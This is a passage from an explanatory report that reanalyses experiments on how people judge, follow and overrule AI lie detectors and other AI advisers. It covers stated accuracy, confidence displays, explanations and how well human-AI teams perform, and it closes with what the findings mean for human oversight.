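The main experiment asked participants how accurate they thought the AI was after its guesses had appeared, and did not pay them for a correct answer. To check whether this had distorted their answers, the researchers recruited another 181 participants, asked them before the guesses appeared, and paid $1.50 for a correct answer. The answers did not differ significantly from those in the main experiment, and the researchers concluded that neither timing nor payment mattered much.

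That conclusion rests on tests that are not very sensitive, most of them on groups of about 30. The groups can reasonably be combined, because none of the 181 people knew anything yet about the AI's accuracy. Together they expected it to be right 64% of the time, compared with 56% in the main experiment's hidden groups, a difference of more than three times its standard error. People seem to expect somewhat more from an AI before they have seen its answers, or when they are paid to think about it. The check changed both the timing and the payment, so it can't separate their effects.

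The gap between before and after was widest for the 20% adviser (66% and 54%) and narrowest for the 60% adviser (61% and 58%). Participants may have noticed a few of the worse adviser's mistakes, though with groups this small the pattern could be due to chance.

The early question had a clearer effect on what people did next:

| Adviser | Hidden, question last | Hidden, question first | Disclosed, question last | Disclosed, question first |
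|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21.5% | 30.7% | 13.6% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 24.3% | 27.3% | 17.1% | 18.7% |
| 60% | 24.9% | 24.5% | 22.9% | 23.3% |

With the 20% adviser, people who had first stated their expectations switched nine or ten points more often, even if they then learned how bad it was. Among those who learned this, accuracy fell by 6.7 points, so disclosure no longer protected them. Perhaps people who have just estimated the AI's ability, with money at stake, find it hard to abandon their estimate, although the same should then have happened with the 40% adviser, and it barely did. Each of these groups had only 30 people, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it much.

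The £0.05 experiment could be improved by asking judges how accurate they believe the tool is before offering them a flag, but the question itself might change how many buy a flag or follow it. A careful version would ask a random half of the judges at the start and the others at the end.

### Choosing among tools of unknown quality

Participants in the game-show experiment never found out during the task whether the AI had been right. In another experiment, feedback did surprisingly little to correct people's beliefs about AI accuracy (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026, *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*). Participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and possibly fake hotel reviews. They could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten AI systems, and they saw straight away whether the result was correct.

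Some of the systems were "lemons", economists' term for bad products that buyers can't tell from good ones. The researchers designed the good systems to be right 90% of the time and the lemons about 15%, and assumed that people would be right about 55% of the time on their own. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons. A system picked at random would be right about 68%, 45% or 23% of the time, so it was worth using only in the group with three lemons.

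When people had no way to tell the systems apart, they used them too little if bad ones were rare and too much if bad ones were common. They learned only slightly from the feedback. This resembles the game-show result, where people treated good and bad advisers much alike because they expected all of them to be middling.

People also relied too little on a good system when they had full information. In one group, nine of the ten systems were lemons, but labels made the good one easy to identify. Participants avoided the lemons, yet they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, and earned about 20% less than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest risk aversion as one possible reason. Their results combine the three tasks, so it's unclear whether people were more reluctant with the hotel reviews than with the loans.

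### What the public thinks of lie detectors

Participants in these experiments had at least seen the task, but much less is known about what people expect of an AI lie detector before they encounter one. Recent polls have concentrated on the polygraph, which measures bodily reactions such as pulse and sweating. They also use verbal categories rather than percentages, so nobody can compare the answers directly with a measured accuracy.

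British opinion on lie detector tests was almost evenly divided in a 2018 YouGov poll, *Around a third consider them not very or not at all effective*. In the poll, 40% of people thought the tests were very or quite effective, 37% thought they were not, and 23% didn't know. Only 4% chose "very effective".

In April 2025 the same company asked 5,081 American adults two more specific questions. YouGov's *How often do you think polygraph tests wrongly label people who are* (2025) covered truthful people whom the test labels as liars, and the other question covered liars whom it labels as truthful. The answers differed by no more than two percentage points in any category, so Americans as a group apparently expect a lie detector to make both kinds of mistake about equally often. That assumption would have been badly wrong for the tool in the £0.05 experiment, which missed 19% of the lies and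 flagged 47% of the true statements.

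## What happens when the tool shows its accuracy and confidence

A lie detector can display its overall accuracy with each flag, along with its *confidence*, meaning how sure it is about that particular statement. The tool in the £0.05 experiment showed neither. Loconte and colleagues varied both in their experiment with a fictitious AI model. They concluded that the more confident the AI is that a statement is a lie, the more people reject its judgement, but their data suggest a less surprising explanation.

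### Two sliders

Each of the 373 participants judged ten short accounts of an operation, a car accident or a missed deadline, half of them truthful. The accounts came from Loconte and Kleinberg's collection, in which the dishonest versions are mostly true. Each account came with a possible motive for lying, such as getting more money from an insurer.

The researchers told participants that the AI was either 54% or 89% accurate, and its predictions were correct about that often. A slider showed each prediction on a scale from −50 (a lie) to +50 (true), where scores near 0 meant low confidence. Participants gave their own answers on an identical slider. They earned £1.80 whether or not they were right, and were not told how an accusation would affect the author.

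The main measure was *deviation*, the participant's answer minus the AI's score. A positive deviation means the participant rated the statement as more believable than the AI did.

| AI's stated accuracy | Average deviation after a lie prediction | After a truth prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 54% | +21.80 | −7.79 |
| 89% | +16.99 | −2.71 |

People deviated more from lie predictions than from truth predictions, and more from the weak model than from the strong one. Deviation from lie predictions also grew with the model's confidence, from 5.8 points at the lowest confidence to 39.5 at the highest for the weak model, and from 7.9 to 26.4 for the strong one.

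Loconte and colleagues had expected people to deviate less from the strong model as its confidence rose, but people deviated more. The researchers interpret this as an aversion to highly confident predictions, especially accusations. Setionago (2026) goes further in the headline of the press article *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, claiming that people do this because they don't want to accuse anyone of lying.

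### Deviation grows even when people follow the AI

Suppose that a participant's answer is a weighted average of the AI's score *a* and the view *o* she would have had without it. If *w* is the weight she puts on the AI, then

answer = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *o*

and her deviation is

answer − *a* = (1 − *w*) × (*o* − *a*).

Unless *w* is 1, the deviation grows as the AI's score moves away from her own view. Suppose her view is +5 and she gives the AI a weight of 0.6. If the AI's score is −5, she answers −1, a deviation of 4 points. If its score is −45, she answers −25, a deviation of 20 points. The AI's greater confidence makes her much more inclined to call the statement a lie, but by this measure she rejects the AI five times as strongly.

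The deviation would grow most steeply for a participant who ignored the AI. For it to stay at 4 points, the participant in the example would have to raise her weight on the AI from 0.6 to 0.92. The researchers' original hypothesis could therefore be correct only if people adopted confident predictions almost unchanged.

The formula also explains why people deviate more from lie predictions than from truth predictions. If people already lean towards believing a statement, as truth bias suggests, a lie prediction is further from their own view than an equally confident truth prediction.

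A better test of rejection is whether the answers themselves move towards "true" as the AI becomes more confident of a lie. The supplement to the paper gives the average deviation at each of five confidence levels. Adding it to the midpoint of the AI's scores at that level gives the average answer:

| AI's score, in points from the middle | Weak model, "lie" | Strong model, "lie" | Weak model, "truth" | Strong model, "truth" |
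|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 | +0.8 | +2.9 | +11.1 | +13.2 |
| About 15 | +1.4 | −2.9 | +14.6 | +19.1 |
| About 25 | −3.5 | −9.6 | +14.4 | +20.8 |
| About 35 | −7.3 | −9.3 | +22.4 | +26.1 |
| About 45 | −5.5 | −18.6 | +22.4 | +29.9 |

The numbers in the two "lie" columns mostly fall from top to bottom, whereas they would rise if people rejected confident accusations. As the AI's score moved 40 points towards "lie", people's average answer moved the same way, by about 6 points for the weak model and 21 for the strong one.

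### How much weight people gave the AI

Fitting a straight line to the ten averages for each model gives an estimate of *w* of about 0.37 for the weak model and 0.56 for the strong one. The lines imply an average view without the AI of +11 in one group and +16 in the other, so both groups leaned towards believing the author. No average is more than 4.5 points from its line, but these are still estimates, because everyone saw the AI's predictions and nobody's unaided view was measured.

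The stated accuracy therefore made a real difference. It also accounts for the interaction that Loconte and colleagues emphasise, in which deviation grew fastest with confidence for the weak model. If people give the weak model less weight, that is bound to happen. (The interaction is small in any case, and stops being statistically significant when the analysis includes the 120 people the researchers had excluded, most of them for failing attention checks.)

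People did not appear especially resistant to confident predictions that a statement was a lie. When the tool predicted a lie, every ten extra points of confidence moved the average answer about two points towards "lie" for the weak model and five for the strong one. When it predicted the truth, the shifts towards "true" were three and four points. The strong model's lie predictions, if anything, persuaded people slightly more than its truth predictions did, but neither model's difference is larger than chance could produce.

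Only one result resembles the headline claim, at the bottom of the weak model's "lie" column. When the model's "lie" predictions went from confident to very confident, the average answer moved 2 points back towards "true", whereas a constant weight would have moved it 4 points towards "lie". The difference is about two standard errors, so people may distrust a poor tool when it shows very high confidence, or the result may be noise.

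People seem to have responded to the label as well as the confidence. Scores of −5 and +5 both indicate almost no confidence, but the average answer differed by 10 points between them, two or three times what the estimated weights imply. A tool that must output either "lie" or "truth" may influence people even when its prediction is close to a guess.

An average weight of 0.37 doesn't show whether all participants moved about a third of the way towards the AI's score, or about a third of them copied it and the rest ignored it. The second possibility resembles the £0.05 experiment, where about a third of judges wanted flags and most of the others seemed to ignore them. The data are public and include ten answers per person, so anyone could check by estimating a weight for each participant.

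### Too much weight on one model and too little on the other

The title of Loconte and colleagues' paper, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, assumes that people should have accepted those judgements, which is wrong for the weak model. Half the statements were lies, so when a model with 54% accuracy predicts a lie, there is a 46% chance that the statement is true, which is −4 on the slider. After the model's most confident accusations, participants' average answer was −5.5, slightly further towards "lie" than its accuracy justified.

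The AI's confidence was also unrelated to whether its predictions were right in this experiment, because the researchers assigned it at random. A prediction of −45 was no more likely to be right than one of −5. Participants couldn't have known this, but those with the weak model had reason to doubt its confidence. Its scores were on average about 25 points from the middle, which suggests confidence of about 75%, but it was right only 54% of the time. The strong model had the same average confidence and was right 89% of the time, so its scores understated its accuracy.

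The next table shows how much the AI's verdict changed people's answers, averaged over the five confidence levels, and how much it should have changed them if the verdict had been their only information.

| AI's accuracy | Average answer after "lie" | After "truth" | Difference | Difference its accuracy justifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | −2.8 | +17.0 | 19.8 | 8 |
| 89% | −7.5 | +21.8 | 29.3 | 78 |

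People gave the strong model only about one and a half times as much influence as the weak one, though nearly ten times as much was justified. They relied too much on the weak model, which was barely better than a coin toss, and far too little on the strong one, which was usually right. In the game-show experiment, people who didn't know their adviser's accuracy treated good and bad advisers much alike. Participants in this study knew each model's accuracy but still treated the two models as more similar than they were.

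### People who thought they could beat the model

After the task, participants compared the AI with themselves and with the average human. The more they thought they outperformed the AI, the further they deviated from it on average, in either direction (rank correlation 0.34). Believing that the average human outperforms the AI was also linked to larger deviations (rank correlation 0.29). Motivation, perceived task difficulty and familiarity with AI were not significantly linked to deviation.

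A correlation of 0.34 means that the belief accounts for about 12% of the variation in participants' deviation ranks. That is more than any belief explained about buying in the £0.05 experiment. However, the comparison makes this belief look stronger than it is, because averaging ten answers per person removes much of the noise that affects a single purchase.

The correlation has two weaknesses. Participants gave their ratings last, as in the £0.05 experiment, and may have adjusted them to fit what they had done. Deviation also depends on how people use the slider. Someone very sure of her own judgement will push the slider towards the ends, which produces large deviations even if she gives the AI as much weight as anyone else. Correlating the belief with each person's estimated weight on the AI would avoid the second problem.

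Even participants with the 89% model rated both the average human and themselves slightly above it on average. The mean ratings were 6.06 for the average human and 5.95 for themselves, on a scale whose midpoint is at most 5.5. With the 54% model, the means were 6.67 and 6.51, so raising the stated accuracy by 35 points lowered these ratings by only about 0.6.

Forgetfulness can't explain this, because the researchers excluded everyone who couldn't pick out the model's stated accuracy, 89%, from a list afterwards. Some participants presumably doubted the figure, and others must have thought that people do better still, although people are right about 54% of the time. These ratings support Loconte and colleagues' view that people resist the AI partly because they overestimate humans' ability. Such overestimates would also explain why telling people the tool's accuracy has so little effect.

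The explanation in Setionago's headline, concern about accusing people, has much less support. The instructions mentioned no consequences for the authors being judged. People also deviated from confident truth predictions by being more suspicious, which a reluctance to accuse can't have caused.

### A stated accuracy works at almost any value

An older experiment, *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (Lai and Tan, 2018), tested what each kind of information adds to the detector's flag. Participants judged whether reviews of Chicago hotels were genuine or deceptive. The reviews came from the TripAdvisor and crowd-worker collection whose flaws make detectors look better than they are. The detector, a simple statistical model based on word counts, was right on 87% of the 320 test reviews.

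Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a small bonus for every correct answer. In some versions, participants saw an explanation of the prediction. One kind, a *heatmap*, shaded the ten words that most influenced the prediction, with darker shades for the more important ones. Another showed the most similar genuine review and the most similar deceptive one from the training data.

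| What participants saw with the review | Their accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The flag | 61.9% |
| The flag and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The flag and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The flag and the model's accuracy (87%) | 74.6% |

Explanations without a flag improved accuracy only slightly. Lai and Tan suspect that even this small improvement came from the three practice reviews, one of which was deceptive and had "my" highlighted many times. One participant reported looking for reviews with a lot of "my" and "I".

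Adding the true accuracy to the flag raised participants' own accuracy by almost 13 points, which seems a strong reason to disclose it. Lai and Tan also told other groups that the same model was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. People followed it a little less as the stated figure fell, but even those told 50% followed it more than people given no figure.

In a choice between two options, 50% accuracy is no better than guessing, yet people followed the model more often when they saw that figure than when they saw none. Lai and Tan attribute this to the difficulty people have interpreting numbers and acting on them. Any figure may also make a tool look as if someone has tested it. When the screen added that 50% accuracy "means that it is correct 5 out of 10 times", people followed the model about 10% less, roughly as often as people who had seen no accuracy figure.

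This helps explain why participants distinguished so poorly between the 54% and 89% models. Like the judges in the £0.05 experiment, people in both studies had no human score to compare with the tool's accuracy. Evidence from other tasks is no more consistent. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, an article on face matching, says that revealing an AI's accuracy has mixed effects on people's performance.

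### Explanations persuade, whether or not the flag is right

Heatmaps raised participants' accuracy almost as much as the statement that the model was 87% accurate, and Lai and Tan see them as a gentler way to get people to use a good model. To test whether the content of the heatmap mattered, they showed some participants one that highlighted random words. These participants followed 73.4% of the flags, compared with 78.7% for those who saw a real heatmap. Judging from participants' accuracy, the share was probably about 65% without any heatmap. On that estimate, random highlighting alone produced more than half of the increase in compliance seen with real heatmaps.

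The real heatmap did little to help people spot the model's mistakes, either. Participants who saw it followed about 79% of the correct flags and 74% of the wrong ones, as calculated from the published accuracy and compliance. If they had followed 78.7% of flags regardless of whether the flags were right, they would have scored about 71%. They scored 72.5%, so the heatmap raised their accuracy mainly by leading them to follow a good model more often. It would presumably have led them to follow a bad model more often too.

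There is a theoretical reason not to expect much more. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an explanation computed only from a model's input and prediction, here the text and the flag, cannot help an ideal reasoner who already has both. It can still help real people by drawing their attention to something they would have missed, but only if they can tell what the highlighted words have to do with lying. Someone who sees "Chicago" highlighted in a review of a Chicago hotel is unlikely to see the connection. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) therefore developed tutorials that teach people the model's patterns before they judge the same reviews.

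Guo and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, which found that explanations did not significantly improve decision quality. The gain on hotel reviews is compatible with that finding. If explanations mainly make people more likely to follow the tool's advice, they help when the tool is much more accurate than its users, and do little good or some harm when it isn't.

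Language models can now explain a detector's flag in ordinary sentences. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake reviews. They mentioned cues such as first-hand detail, a coherent story, plausible emotion and the reviewer's likely motive. The researchers then instructed a language model to explain a detector's predictions in those terms, and 166 other people compared these explanations with highlighted words. The written explanations did better on understandability, satisfaction, trust, persuasiveness and support for decisions.

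These are ratings of the explanations, and a persuasive explanation is useful only if the flag is right. The method also carries a particular risk in lie detection, because it deliberately explains predictions with cues that people already believe in, and people who rely on their own cues do barely better than chance. An explanation that a flagged review "lacks first-hand detail" may convince a reader because it matches what she already thinks, even if the detector was responding to something else. Naveed and colleagues acknowledge that written explanations can persuade people too much without giving them real understanding.

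Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions in general, participants first decided alone, then with an AI's prediction, and finally with an explanation as well. The prediction barely changed their average confidence (3.66 before and 3.61 after). The explanation raised it to 3.81 but did not improve their accuracy. The published statistics suggest a small sample of about 27 people.

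In the same experiment, people who were more confident at the start were less likely to adopt a prediction that contradicted their judgment. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting it by about 42%. Loconte and colleagues found the same link between self-belief and resistance, but here participants stated their confidence before they saw the AI's prediction, so they can't have reported it to justify rejecting the prediction.

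Explanations don't always have that effect on confidence. In an experiment with about 208 people, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's verdict, explanations of its uncertainty and no explanation. The three groups were equally confident in their decisions and reported relying on the AI about equally. People were more confident in their own decisions when the AI displayed high certainty (an average of about 5.9 out of 7) than when it displayed low certainty (about 5.6).

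That fits the reanalysis of the slider experiment, where people's answers moved further in the AI's direction as its confidence rose, and is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to confident machines. A seller who inflated the displayed confidence could therefore expect customers to follow the tool more, at least if its stated accuracy is high. With the 54% model, the most confident accusations were no more persuasive than slightly less confident ones, so stating a tool's true accuracy may partly protect customers against exaggerated confidence.

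## Whether a person with the tool beats the tool alone

People who see a tool's flags follow some and reject others. Rejecting a flag improves accuracy only if the flag is more likely to be wrong than right. If the tool is right two times in three, a person has to pick out the minority of cases where it is probably wrong. Several experiments measured the accuracy of people alone, the tool alone, and people using the tool, which shows how well people do this.

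### Overruling a model at random

Kleinberg and Verschuere ran one of the earliest of these experiments, reported in *How human judgment impairs automated deception detection performance* (2020) and published in a journal as *How humans impair automated deception detection performance* (2021). They collected 1,640 written descriptions of plans for the next seven days. The liars described another participant's plan as their own, much as in the £0.05 experiment. The researchers trained a model on 80% of the descriptions, using counts of words in 93 categories, and it classified 69% of the rest correctly.

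The researchers then recruited 586 judges. Each judge rated five of the remaining descriptions on a slider from 0 (certainly truthful) to 100 (certainly deceptive) and earned £0.25 for every correct judgement. For one group, the slider started in the middle. For a second group, it started at the model's estimate and could be moved anywhere. For a third group, it also started at the model's estimate but could be moved by no more than 10 points. Each description got about three ratings per group, and the researchers averaged these before scoring.

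| | Accuracy | Lies caught | Honest writers accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69% | 76% | 40% |
| People alone | 50% | 24% | 22% |
| People free to overrule the model | 51% | 25% | 24% |
| People limited to 10 points | 67% | 60% | 26% |

People who were free to overrule the model did no better than people who never saw it. The published counts show why. Their verdict differed from the model's on 165 of 310 descriptions, and they were right on 51 of those, or 31%. The model was wrong on 31% of all the descriptions, so they would have done equally well by choosing which verdicts to overrule at random. (This is the most extreme result of its kind. In the £0.05 experiment, judges who saw flags were 10 points more accurate than those who did not.)

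The limited group stayed close to the model because they had little choice. They reversed its prediction on 51 descriptions and were right on 23. They wrongly labelled far fewer honest writers as liars than the model did, which might justify the lies they missed if false accusations are very harmful. But anyone using the model alone could get a similar result by requiring a higher score before calling a statement a lie.

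The *area under the curve*, or AUC, allows a comparison that doesn't depend on that threshold. The curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of honest people accused, for every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true statement. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The model's AUC was 0.75 and the limited group's was 0.74, so there is no sign that the group's adjustments added information. The AUC of the people who could overrule freely was 0.49.

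People were not more accurate than the model even where its predictions were uncertain. On the 180 descriptions that it scored as 40% to 60% likely to be lies, the model was right 62% of the time, the limited group 59% and the free group 55%.

### Flags before and after a video

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2025), in *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, tested whether people make better use of a flag if they see it before they have formed an opinion. Their material came from the British television game show *Golden Balls*. In the final round, two contestants talk briefly and then each secretly choose to "split" or "steal" a prize that averaged over £13,000. If both split, they share it. If only one steals, that contestant takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. Contestants almost always say they will split, but 46% steal.

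The researchers trained an algorithm on 302 contestants, using their facial expressions, voices, words, age and gender, and the size of the prize. Its predictions were correct for 65.6% of the 128 contestants who were not in the training data. In a first experiment, 615 people who watched the conversations were right 53.5% of the time.

In a second experiment, 597 people watched the same 20 videos. One group saw no flags. The other two groups saw flags on four of the videos, either before or after watching them. Two flags marked a contestant as very likely to steal, and two as very unlikely to. Three of every four flags were right, but nobody learned how accurate the algorithm was.

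| Share of correct guesses | No flags | Flag after the video | Flag before the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contestants flagged as unlikely to steal | 62.7% | 62.6% | 66.6% |
| Contestants flagged as likely to steal | 40.7% | 46.9% | 60.9% |
| Average of the two | 51.7% | 54.8% | 63.8% |

Flags that came first raised accuracy by 12 points, while flags that came afterwards raised it by only 3, which could easily be due to chance. The advantage of early flags is slightly overstated, because the group that got them was also about 3 points more accurate on videos without flags, even before the first flag appeared. After adjusting for this, early flags raised accuracy by about 10 points.

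Serra-Garcia and Gneezy attribute the difference to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Someone who has read "very likely to steal" watches for signs of greed, while someone who already thinks the contestant seems nice judges the flag by that impression. When asked how they dealt with flagged videos, 71% of those who saw flags first described relying at least partly on the algorithm, compared with 35% of those who saw them afterwards. Both groups thought the flags were right about 60% of the time and spent about the same time on each video.

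By this account, people rely more on a flag they see early but are no better at spotting when it is wrong, so an early flag from a bad tool should do more harm than a late one. People sometimes follow late flags too. Buyers in the £0.05 experiment had already seen the statement when they asked for a flag, and they followed nearly all the flags they received.

Even with early flags, people were about 11 points less accurate than if they had followed every flag. In another experiment, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy gave participants the option of letting the algorithm make their predictions on flagged videos, and 53% took it. Delegating eliminates this loss as long as the flags remain as accurate.

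### A strong model gets worse and a weak one doesn't

The experiment with the fictitious AI model shows how the result depends on the tool. Loconte and colleagues compared the AUC of the model's scores with that of the answers people gave after seeing them:

| Model's stated accuracy | AUC of the model alone | AUC of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| 89% | 0.90 (0.88 to 0.92) | 0.76 (0.73 to 0.79) |
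| 54% | 0.54 (0.51 to 0.57) | 0.57 (0.54 to 0.60) |

The ranges are 99% confidence intervals. People made the strong model's predictions much worse. They may have slightly improved the weak model's predictions, but the difference is not statistically significant.

The loss likely came from people averaging a good score with their own opinion, which was little better than a guess. This added noise, which does more harm when the score is better. With the weak model, the score and the opinion were both poor, so averaging them did no harm. Truth bias alone can't explain the loss, because moving every answer the same distance towards "true" would have kept the answers in the same order and left the AUC unchanged.

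The experiments that reported accuracy show a similar pattern. The last column of this table gives the improvement that people got from the tool as a share of the improvement they would have got by following it every time:

| Task and form of help | People alone | Tool alone | People with the tool | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for the week, free to overrule | 50% | 69% | 51% | 5% |
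| Plans for the week, limited to 10 points | 50% | 69% | 67% | 89% |
| Weekend plans, flag shown to everyone | 46% | 67% | 56% | 49% |
| *Golden Balls*, flag after the video | 52% | 75% | 55% | 13% |
| *Golden Balls*, flag before the video | 52% | 75% | 64% | 52% |
| *To Tell the Truth*, adviser known to be 60% accurate | 36% | 60% | 46% | 42% |
| Hotel reviews, flag and stated accuracy | 51% | 87% | 75% | 65% |

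The tool always helped people at least a little, but people using it always did worse than the tool alone. The closest case to an exception is an older study of hotel reviews, described by Kleinberg and Verschuere. Assisted people and the best model were both right about 95% of the time. Kleinberg and Verschuere suspect that flaws in such review collections made the task so easy that nobody could improve on the model.

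### Two kinds of error in the £0.05 experiment

Accuracy gives missed lies and false accusations equal weight. The judges in the £0.05 experiment accused people much less often than the tool did, so someone who thinks false accusations are worse might prefer the judges' decisions. The published figures can be used to check whether those decisions are better by that standard.

In the treatment where everyone got a flag, the judges read 255 lies and 255 true statements. According to the supplement by von Schenk and colleagues, they caught 94 of the lies (36.9%). They made 155 accusations in total, so they also accused 61 honest authors (23.9%). The table compares their errors with those of two simple policies that require no judgement.

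| Policy | Lies missed | Honest authors accused |
|---|---|---|
| Accuse nobody | 255 | 0 |
| Follow every flag | 49 | 120 |
| Judges shown the flags | 161 | 61 |

Suppose that accusing an honest author is *c* times as bad as missing a lie. Measured in missed lies, the total harm is

- 255 if nobody is accused,
- 49 + 120*c* if the tool decides, and
- 161 + 61*c* if the judges decide.

Following the tool does less harm than the judges do if 49 + 120*c* is less than 161 + 61*c*, which holds when *c* is below 112/59, or about 1.90. Accusing nobody does less harm than the judges do if 255 is less than 161 + 61*c*, which holds when *c* is above 94/61, or about 1.54. So at least one of these policies does less harm than the judges at every value of *c*, and both do when *c* is between about 1.54 and 1.90.

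| A false accusation is this many times as bad as a missed lie | Accuse nobody | Follow every flag | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 255 | 109 | 192 |
| 1 | 255 | 169 | 222 |
| 1.7 | 255 | 253 | 265 |
| 3 | 255 | 409 | 344 |

A graph shows the same result, with the share of honest authors accused on the horizontal axis and the share of lies caught on the vertical axis. Accusing nobody is the point (0%, 0%), and always following the tool is (47.1%, 80.8%). Someone could reach any point on the straight line between them by following the tool on a random selection of statements and believing the rest. The judges accused 23.9% of honest authors and caught 36.9% of lies, while the line is at 41.1% for the same share of honest authors accused. Someone who followed the tool on a random half of the statements would have accused about as many honest authors as the judges did and caught about 9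 more liars.

Changing the share of lies affects these sums in the same way as changing *c*, so the conclusion holds for any mix of lies and truths, as long as the error rates of the tool and the judges don't change.

The sample is too small to show that the judges were below the line. The gap is 4.2 percentage points, with a standard error of about 5.5 even when the tool's record on these 510 statements is treated as exact. The judges' true position could be anywhere from 15 points below the line to 7 points above it. It is well established that the tool did better when both errors count equally, since its 10-point lead in accuracy is more than four standard errors.

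If the gap is real, differences in values can't explain it. Even if judges who cared little about authors followed every flag and those who cared a lot accused nobody, their combined results would lie on the line. The results could fall below it only if some judges made accusations on worse grounds than the tool's. The judges who never saw a flag did this, accusing 22.7% of honest authors but only 15.7% of liars.

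The buyers did no better. Of the 160 buyers, 93 made an accusation and the same number judged correctly, so they must have accused exactly half of the honest authors they read. If about half of the statements they read were lies, they caught roughly 66% of the liars. The tool caught 81% and accused slightly fewer honest authors.

That comparison is weaker than the first for two reasons. With about 80 statements of each kind, each of the buyers' rates could be off by 11 points. The buyers also chose to buy the tool's prediction, probably in part because they found their statement hard to judge, and the tool may have been less accurate on those statements too. Von Schenk and colleagues do not report how accurate the tool was on the buyers' statements alone.

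### The same pattern outside lie detection

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to writing. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. To make results from different tasks comparable, the paper reports differences as Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

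On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). That standard is a little too demanding because it takes the better of two imprecise scores, which probably accounts for some of the shortfall. But the combination beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), and did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54), as it is at detecting lies from text.

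One of the experiments used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on different tasks, two of which make the contrast clear:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when the AI is wrong. Both tasks left room to improve on the AI. If people's errors are unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two is right on 88% of the reviews and 95% of the birds, which is the upper limit for a person using the AI. People classifying birds got most of the way to that limit, but people reading reviews were less accurate than the AI alone.

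The same team has since built a system of AI agents that automatically finds new experiments, extracts their results and updates the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) reports the system's results as of October 2026, from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI by itself.

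Their criteria exclude simple classifiers and fictitious AI, so this evidence is largely separate from the lie-detection experiments. It suggests that the problem persists with newer models. The agents may have misread some papers, although the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second AI system agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after reading them in full.

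### When a person adds something

A person can improve on the tool without being more accurate than it overall. Suppose a judge knows a fact about one statement in ten that lets her decide correctly 95% of the time, and can only guess on the rest. Alone she is right 54.5% of the time, about the human average. Suppose also that the tool is right 67% of the time on both kinds of statement. If she uses her own judgment where she knows such a fact and follows the tool on the rest, she is right 69.8% of the time.

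| What the judge does | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 67% |
| Overrules only where she knows a fact | 70% |
| Also replaces half of the remaining flags with her own guess | 62% |

Her knowledge adds three points if she acts only on it, but she loses more than that if she also acts on her hunches. To improve on the tool, she needs information it lacks and the ability to tell that information from a mere impression.

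Kleinberg and Verschuere hoped that judges would have relevant knowledge that the program lacked. Their example is a traveller who plans to take the London Underground from Stansted Airport, which the network doesn't reach. A person who knows London would notice this mistake, which a program that counts words would miss. But every writer in their experiment had a different plan, and judges rarely knew enough about a stranger's week to notice anything implausible. They suggest repeating the test in a setting that all the judges know well.

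Extra information helps only if it is relevant. Viewers of *Golden Balls* could see gestures and handshakes that the algorithm had no access to, but they still did barely better than chance. The algorithm made good use of simple facts such as the contestant's age and the size of the prize.

People also have trouble learning which of their impressions to trust. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy told 159 participants immediately after each guess what the contestant had done, but the participants became no more accurate over 20 videos. Their estimates of how many guesses they had got right were unrelated to the actual number.

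The person and the tool could instead do different parts of the task. For an insurance claim, the tool could score the wording while a person telephones the garage named in it to ask whether the car was ever there. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024, the AI gave a complete answer and a person then accepted or changed it. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task from the start, too few to tell whether this helps. In the 2026 update, combinations with some division of labour did better than those without, relative to the stronger partner working alone, though the researchers warn that those experiments may differ in other ways too.

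## What the evidence implies for human oversight

In most of the experiments, people who overruled a lie detector were not much better than chance at choosing which flags to reject. This matters for human oversight because an overseer has to know how reliable the tool is, notice when it errs, and overrule it only then.

The experiments provide the most evidence on whether people are willing to overrule a machine, and they leave little doubt that people are. They measured only indirectly whether people notice the machine's errors, by checking whether the flags people overruled were wrong more often than the rest. No experiment followed one user for months, which is how long an overseer might need to discover that a tool does badly on, say, statements made through an interpreter. The closest they came was giving people immediate feedback over 20 or 30 decisions, and people learned little from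 it.

The judges in the £0.05 experiment were also limited to choosing between "true" and "lie", while a real officer who doubts a flag can ask another question or check a document.
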